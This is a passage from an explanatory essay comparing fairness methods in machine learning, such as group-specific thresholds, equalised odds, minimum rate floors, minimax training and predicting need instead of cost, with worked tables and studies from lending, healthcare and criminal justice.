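They also used only tables of personal records, on which gradient boosting produces scores that are probably close to the best possible. Results may differ for images and text. Because large networks can memorise their training images, a developer would have to set the thresholds on other images. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues experimented on photographs and found that networks trained with a fairness penalty behaved much as if they had a separate threshold for each group. This offers some indirect support for thresholds, but the experiments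 did not test whether setting them afterwards would have been more accurate.

### When the scores leave out what matters

Setting thresholds afterwards can fail badly if training for accuracy discards information that one group needs. Cruz and Hardt cite a 2017 paper by Woodworth and colleagues, *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, which gives examples of loss functions and predictors for which post-processing is not optimal.

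For example, suppose a bank may use only one of two facts about each applicant, half of each group would repay, and 80% of applicants belong to group A.

| Fact used | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall | Overall, with equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training for accuracy selects the first fact, which predicts no better than a coin toss in group B. No threshold can then separate B's good borrowers from its bad ones, so equalised odds requires the bank's decisions in group A to be no better than chance too. If the second fact gives equal error rates in both groups, training with a fairness term would select it and keep 75% accuracy.

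The example depends on the model being limited to one fact. A flexible model would use both facts, and Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. A bank with a very simple model, or with little data on one group, has more reason to worry. It can check for this failure by comparing the model's AUC in each group before setting thresholds.

### Two standards and a coin toss

Separate thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which is the practical and legal drawback described earlier. Menon and Williamson's rule needs only the estimate q, but it brings back the problem of the short-haired women in the hiring simulation.

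Weerts and colleagues direct their argument from Goodhart's law at this method in particular. They discuss a common objection that using different thresholds holds people to different standards. As in the diabetes example, it implies that the same mistake matters more in one group than in the other. Setting a threshold of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B means counting a bad loan as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful rejection in A, but only two-thirds as bad in B.

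There may be good reasons for such a difference, for example if people in B find it harder to get credit elsewhere. But the procedure does not require one. It picks whichever thresholds close the gap with the fewest or least serious mistakes, and the relative weights this gives to different mistakes are a by-product that nobody has chosen. A fairness term has the same effect, but it is harder to see.

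Randomising is harder to defend, because two people with identical files can get different answers, and the bank can give the rejected one no reason except a coin toss. Hardt and colleagues limit the coin toss to people between two thresholds, but Weerts and colleagues reply that nothing limits how far apart the thresholds are. The toss can therefore settle cases that aren't borderline. In the example above, it determines the outcome for 70 of the 200 people in A, whose chances of repaying range from 33% to 75%. In an extreme case, it could do so for the whole group.

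A bank can often avoid randomising by accepting a small gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equalised odds requires randomising, but allowing a 5-point gap does not. The problem also arises outside post-processing, since the reductions method usually produces a random mixture of models.

### An audit of thresholds in practice

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) examined who loses when thresholds enforce equalised odds. Tomar compared ordinary training with four fairness methods on four prediction tasks that used US census data. One method set separate thresholds, and the other three reweighted or mixed the training examples. Tomar repeated the audit across 28 ways of splitting each task's data, by year or by state, with five random seeds for each.

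Tomar looked at cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point, and checked whether things had got worse for groups defined by both traits, such as Black women. A case counted as worse if the gap between these groups grew by at least one percentage point, or if accuracy for the worst-off group fell by at least half a point.

Such changes also happen by chance, so as a baseline Tomar applied the same test to pairs of ordinary models trained with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of training data. The second column of results reports balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, instead of accuracy.

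| Method | Cases that got worse | Using balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| Mixing examples within groups | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Baseline: ordinary models, different seeds | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Mixing examples across states and years | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Reweighting examples | 29.6% | 26.0% |

The second column is the fairer comparison, because Tomar's program chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the other methods aimed for ordinary accuracy. Separate thresholds still did much worse there than every other method.

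Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the whole population and by 3.2 points in the worst-off of the smaller groups, so the losses did not fall mainly on the worst-off. Ordinary accuracy fell by 13.3 points in both. Tomar concludes that the thresholds met their constraint by levelling down, as one would expect if every group must be at a point that the least predictable group can reach.

An auditor would have rejected most of these models anyway, because only 1.7% of the cases with separate thresholds were within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Of those 256 cases, 61.7% got worse, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% baseline. The danger is greatest for a developer who enforces equalised odds automatically, without checking how much accuracy is lost.

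Tomar's results are compatible with those of Cruz and Hardt, who compared methods at the same size of gap and found that thresholds gave the best accuracy. Tomar compared thresholds that enforced equalised odds with methods that did not have to, so the study does not show that reweighting would do better if it had to close the same gap. It also did not test a penalty or constraint in training. It does show how much enforcing equalised odds can reduce accuracy, even with a method that Cruz and Hardt found hard to beat.

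### Is this any less naive?

Separate thresholds avoid several of the technical objections to a fairness term. The bank can calculate the gap directly, so it does not need a surrogate that may be zero when the gap is not. It can set the thresholds on data the model has not memorised, and change them when its applicants change. It keeps the order of the scores within each group unless it randomises. It still needs enough data, since Narla found that adjusting thresholds can widen a gap that was already small.

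The moral objections remain, because the procedure of Hardt and colleagues still optimises with a fairness metric as its constraint. It adjusts a few thresholds instead of a whole model, and biased labels can distort its results just as they can distort the results of training with a fairness term.

Setting thresholds after training makes the choice easier to question. A hospital's ethics committee can look at thresholds of 1% and 2.2% for a diabetes test and ask why they differ, which it could not easily do with a network trained under a fairness penalty. It can also choose the thresholds based on other factors, such as what the test costs a patient and how much early treatment helps. The hospital would then no longer be optimising for a fairness metric, though it could still measure the gap and investigate the cause.

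Hardt and colleagues caution that meeting their metric should not count as proof of fairness, and that developers should adjust thresholds only when they can no longer improve the features and the data.

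## What could replace a penalty on group differences?

A hospital whose system misses too many cancers among Black patients can ask its developers to raise the detection rate for those patients without requiring the same rate in every group. Several proposals similarly keep the optimisation but change its target. Others leave the objective alone and change what the model predicts, the data it learns from, or the decision it informs.

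### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a "minimum rate constraint", a floor that every group must reach:

minimise error subject to rate_g ≥ k for every group g

The floor can apply to each group's true positive rate, selection rate or precision, depending on which one harms people when it is low. Lowering one group's rate never helps to meet the floor, so a floor creates no incentive to level down.

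In the earlier cancer example, the original system found 80 of 100 cancers among white patients and 60 of 100 among Black patients. The table compares equal true positive rates with two possible floors.

| Requirement | White patients' cancers found | Black patients' cancers found | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal rates | 69 | 69 | 4 |
| Floor of 69% | 80 | 69 | 2 |
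| Floor of 80% | 80 | 80 | 16 |

A developer who used the lower floor would find as many cancers among Black patients as one who required equality, with half the extra mistakes and no loss to white patients. But the lower floor leaves a gap of 11 points, so a developer judged only on the gap would reject it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern on the Adult census data, where they compared selection rates for men and women. Demographic parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A floor at the men's original rate raised women to that rate and left decisions about men unchanged, but it reduced accuracy more than parity did. A lower floor, set at the women's rate under parity, was more accurate than parity, and women did just as well. Only parity reduced accuracy for men. These results are all from training data.

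Floors are easy to program. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, including Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2024) presents a toolkit that lets users maximise accuracy while requiring a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group, using a single line of code. The program tries combinations of group thresholds on data kept back from training. If no combination meets the floor, it returns the one that comes closest. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In a test on the Adult dataset, the search took 0.04 seconds with two groups, 0.8 seconds with four and 43 seconds with five.

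The main difficulty is choosing the floor. The data don't show whether a hospital should require a true positive rate of 69% or 80%, and it could meet any such floor by flagging everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it is an advantage that the people involved must openly discuss how much harm is acceptable. Floors also tend to increase the number of people selected, which is a problem when places are scarce.

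### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax training needs no floor. It looks for the model h whose worst group does as well as possible:

minimise over h the largest error_g(h)

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm for this, which resembles the game in the reductions method:

1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population.
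2. The learner trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' errors.
3. The procedure multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × error_g), where η is the step size, so groups with large errors count for more in the next round.
4. After many rounds, the finished classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

The weights are never negative. Methods that equalise errors sometimes need a negative weight, which rewards the model for making mistakes about the group it serves best.

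Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and no available model has an error below 20% for group C.

| Requirement | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% | 26% | 16.0% |
| Equal errors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20.0% |
| Floor: accuracy of at least 78% | 10% | 17% | 22% | 16.3% |
| Minimax | 12% | 20% | 20% | 17.3% |

C's error is the same under equality as under minimax, but A's is eight points higher. The worst error is 20% in both rows, so the minimax formula alone does not distinguish between them. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a ceiling. A ceiling of 20% gives the minimax row, and one of 22% gives the row with the floor.

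Minimax can also neglect the second-worst group. Suppose two models both have a worst group error of 20%. The other two groups have errors of 9% and 19% under the first model, and 15% each under the second. The first model has the lower overall error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the worst error, then the second-worst, and so on, which would favour the second model.

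On the COMPAS criminal records, Diana and colleagues compared a minimax model with one that equalised errors across groups defined by race and by sex. Under minimax, the worst group had an error of about 32.5% and the best about 29.5%. Equalising the errors raised them to between 38% and 39% for every group, so every group did better under minimax. They measured both models on training data and used the same fairly simple type of classifier for each. In another test, on predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, equalising errors across seasons raised them for autumn and winter without lowering them for any other season.

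Minimax has the opposite weakness when one group is very hard to predict. If the only way to reduce C's error from 20% to 19.9% were to raise A's from 12% to 19.9%, strict minimax would do it. A ceiling avoids this, but somebody has to choose it. If the hardest group is also small, its measured error is mostly noise, and the procedure may adjust the whole model to suit a few unusual people.

For flexible models, minimax often changes nothing. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that such models tend to be as accurate as possible for each group already, so minimax gives the same result as ordinary training. It makes a difference when the groups are defined partly by the outcome, for example as women with high incomes. In their test on Adult, the columns show accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of sex and income, and for everyone:

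| Method | Worst combination | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Group thresholds chosen afterwards | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Thresholds chosen after training did slightly better than minimax on both measures. The minimax model had reached 85.2% on its training data for the worst combination, so it had also overfitted.

### Counting consequences instead of mistakes

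An error rate counts all mistakes of the same kind equally, whatever happens to the person afterwards. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) instead start from the outcomes a policymaker wants and search for the decisions that best achieve them.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the example of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Clients who miss a court date risk arrest and weeks or months in jail, and some miss theirs because they have no transport. The office could pay for rides, but not for everyone. If it gave rides to the clients whose chance of attending would rise most per dollar, it would favour people living near the courthouse, whose rides are cheap. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. Assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got one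 would attend, the researchers estimate that an office with a budget of $80,000 would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

They define the value of a policy as

U = average value of outcomes − Σ_g λ_g × | spending per person in g − spending per person overall |

and maximise it within the budget. The first term can give extra weight to some people, such as clients who often meet the police and are therefore more likely to be arrested for a missed date.

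The second term is itself a penalty on group differences, but the gap it penalises is in money spent on people, and the formula weighs that gap against court attendance instead of prediction error. This makes λ easier to interpret. In one simulation, attending court was worth 1, missing it was worth 0, and λ was 0.004. A one-dollar departure from average spending in one group therefore counted as much as four missed court dates per 1,000 clients. A policymaker can say whether that seems right, but would find it hard to do the same for a weight on the gap in a training objective. With this λ, one of the methods tested spent $2.21 less than the $5 average on each Vietnamese client, compared with $3.36 less without the penalty.

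Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also asked 136 US adults how they would divide rides to court between Black and white residents if Black residents lived further away. Most would accept more people going to jail for missed court dates if it meant Black residents got more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black residents about half the rides, but people within each party disagreed widely.

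That disagreement is a problem for the method, which needs one agreed statement of how much outcomes are worth. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that getting this from people is complex, and that officials may not want to say openly how they would trade off race against efficiency. One solution is to show officials pairs of realistic results and infer λ from their choices.

The method also needs more knowledge than prediction does. A model can learn from old records who is likely to miss court, but the office needs to know who would attend only if given a ride. To find out, it would usually have to run an experiment. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that equal error rates and strict parity give worse results than their own policy, but they measure results by a utility they chose themselves. Someone with different preferences might favour one of the other policies.

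### Letting people choose among many models

People who cannot state their preferences in advance may still be able to choose between finished models. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, propose a procedure with three stages:

1. A search program varies ordinary design settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeps every model that is Pareto-optimal on a performance measure and four fairness metrics.
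2. The people responsible look at which metrics conflict in this particular case, and at what the conflicts would mean for applicants. They then give each objective a weight.
3. The program selects the model with the best weighted sum.

This extends the idea of mapping the Pareto front before choosing by including several fairness metrics instead of one. The extra metrics matter because the conflicts varied considerably across the five datasets Robertson and colleagues tested, so a developer could not have looked them up in advance.

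They illustrate the procedure with US law school records and two invented parties, a university and its diversity committee. The parties first agree to give performance and demographic parity a weight of 0.5 each. They then compare two models with similar error. One accepts 13% of Black applicants and has a selection gap of 18 points. The other accepts 8% and has a gap of 23 points, but treats applicants with similar qualifications more consistently. The first model also accepts more unqualified Black applicants, and both parties worry that if these students struggled, prejudiced people would see their views as confirmed. They cut the weight on parity to 0.2 and give the other 0.3 to consistency.

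Robertson and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge, that a compromise is possible, but real negotiations may not go so smoothly. The procedure can offer only models that the search has found, and its last step is a weighted sum, which can miss some Pareto-optimal models. The parties in the example also never ask whether first-year grades, which the model predicts, are the right basis for admission.

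### Predicting need instead of cost

Changing what a model predicts can matter more than changing how it is trained. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the US healthcare algorithm mentioned earlier, which used costs as a proxy for medical need. Hospitals use such algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments. The researchers had the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital.

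The algorithm predicted costs similarly well for both groups, in that white and Black patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care and partly because of how doctors and Black patients interact. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

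Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data without using race, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

They also simulated enrolling 1.3% of the sample, the share that the hospital had actually enrolled:

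| Who gets a place | Black patients' share of places | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the hospital enrolled | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Predicting health reached more illness and more Black patients, but less spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost. (The paper's best-known figure, a rise in Black patients' share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different simulation. It replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until those at the threshold were equally ill.)

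A fairness term could have made things worse here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so demographic parity would have required them to make up 11.9% of those selected. Their share under the cost model was already higher, so a penalty on the selection gap would have taken places away from Black patients, who were sicker.

Choosing a better outcome was quick and needed no new data, but this approach works only when a better outcome is available. Chronic conditions appear in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed them, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The sickest patients also may not be the ones whom extra nursing would help most.

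### Finding out why a model fails a group

If the outcome is right but predictions are worse for one group, the remedy depends on the cause. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias here has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the error that comes from a model being systematically wrong, for instance because it is too simple. Variance comes from the model depending too much on which people happened to be in the training data. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in the three parts. For example:

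| | Group A | Group B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 8% | 2 |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| Variance | 2% | 9% | 7 |
| Total error | 10% | 20% | 10 |

Most of this gap comes from variance, so the developer should collect more examples from group B. If doubling their number halved the variance, B's error would fall to 15.5% and nobody in A would lose anything. A more flexible model might reduce the bias. To reduce the noise, the developer would need new information about people in B, such as a medical test that works better for them.

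The paper also proves that if noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap on average only by using new information or by making more mistakes than necessary. In the example, unlimited data and a perfect model would still leave errors of 6% and 8%. A fairness term could remove the remaining two-point gap only by making predictions for A less accurate than they could be.

Nobody knows the three parts exactly, but a developer can get some idea of them by training the model on increasingly large portions of the data. If B's error is still falling when the data run out, more examples will probably help, unless the model is being trained to predict the wrong outcome. With more records of Black patients' costs, the hospital could have predicted those costs more precisely and still overlooked the same illnesses.

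### Five things a model leaves out

All the remedies so far rely on building a better model. Selbst and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers too often treat fairness as a property of the model alone and ignore the people and institutions around it. They describe five errors, or "traps", and cases discussed earlier illustrate most of them.

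| Trap | The error | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Studying the model without the people who act on its output | Doctors made the final choice in the healthcare programme, so a fair score would not have guaranteed fair enrolment |
| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting it does not suit | Equal selection rates can correct biased appraisals in hiring, but they deny useful diabetes tests to some patients |
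| Formalism | Assuming that a formula can capture all that fairness means | People refused loans complained that nobody could negotiate with the computer, and no group metric measures that |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a new tool changes the way people behave | Judges who are shown a risk score may start to give risk more weight than other reasons for release |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether the problem needs technology | Amsterdam's advisory council objected to screening every welfare applicant when about 3% of applications were fraudulent |

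The traps apply to the alternatives as well as to fairness penalties. A floor on true positive rates is still a formula, and the doctors in the healthcare programme could undo the benefits of a better prediction, though they may have corrected a little of the algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

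But the list is more useful for finding faults than for deciding what to do. A bank that avoids all five traps must still choose whom to lend to, and its choice will produce some gap between groups.

### Changing the decision, or using no model

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict between fairness metrics looks inescapable because researchers consider one decision at a time. They take as given that base rates differ between groups and that an unfavourable decision will do serious harm. Green would have reformers work on both conditions. They could reduce the inequality that makes the base rates differ, or change the institution so that less depends on the prediction. Only then would they ask whether an algorithm can help, and sometimes it won't.

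An office can try to share out rides to court fairly, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that judges could also be discouraged from jailing people who miss a court date. Fewer people would then be harmed by not getting a ride, whichever group they belonged to.

The same approach would make the conflict between metrics in criminal justice less serious without solving it. Suppose a court used its risk scores to decide who got a telephone reminder rather than who stayed in jail. If base rates differed, Chouldechova's identity would still apply and the groups' false positive rates might be as far apart as before, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary phone call instead of jail.

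Giving up a model may not solve the original problem. Amsterdam's return to caseworkers did not address the advisory council's objection, since the city still had to decide which applications to investigate. To address it, the city would have had to investigate fewer people or change the welfare rules.

### What a developer can do in the meantime

Defenders of fairness terms can reply that such reforms are slow and that developers rarely control them. A developer at a bank cannot repair its applicants' schools or change debt law, but may be able to retrain a model within a week. If the current model treats one group badly, people in that group have little reason to wait for a better society. The two approaches are also compatible, since a city can improve its schools while its largest employer corrects for biased appraisals.

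This is a good reply to Green, but a weaker one to the other proposals. Setting a floor takes no longer than setting a penalty, and Obermeyer and colleagues changed the outcome using data the hospital already had. A temporary correction can also delay the permanent one, as in the example where closing a gap in treatment rates hid the need for a better test. Mittelstadt and colleagues want their floors to come with wider reforms, such as better access to healthcare, and say that technical fixes alone are often "only a plaster".

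In US lending, the search for less discriminatory alternatives already involves choosing among many models. But Meta's settlement over housing ads set no minimum number of people an ad should reach. Such a minimum would have stopped Meta from meeting its targets by showing the ads to fewer people.
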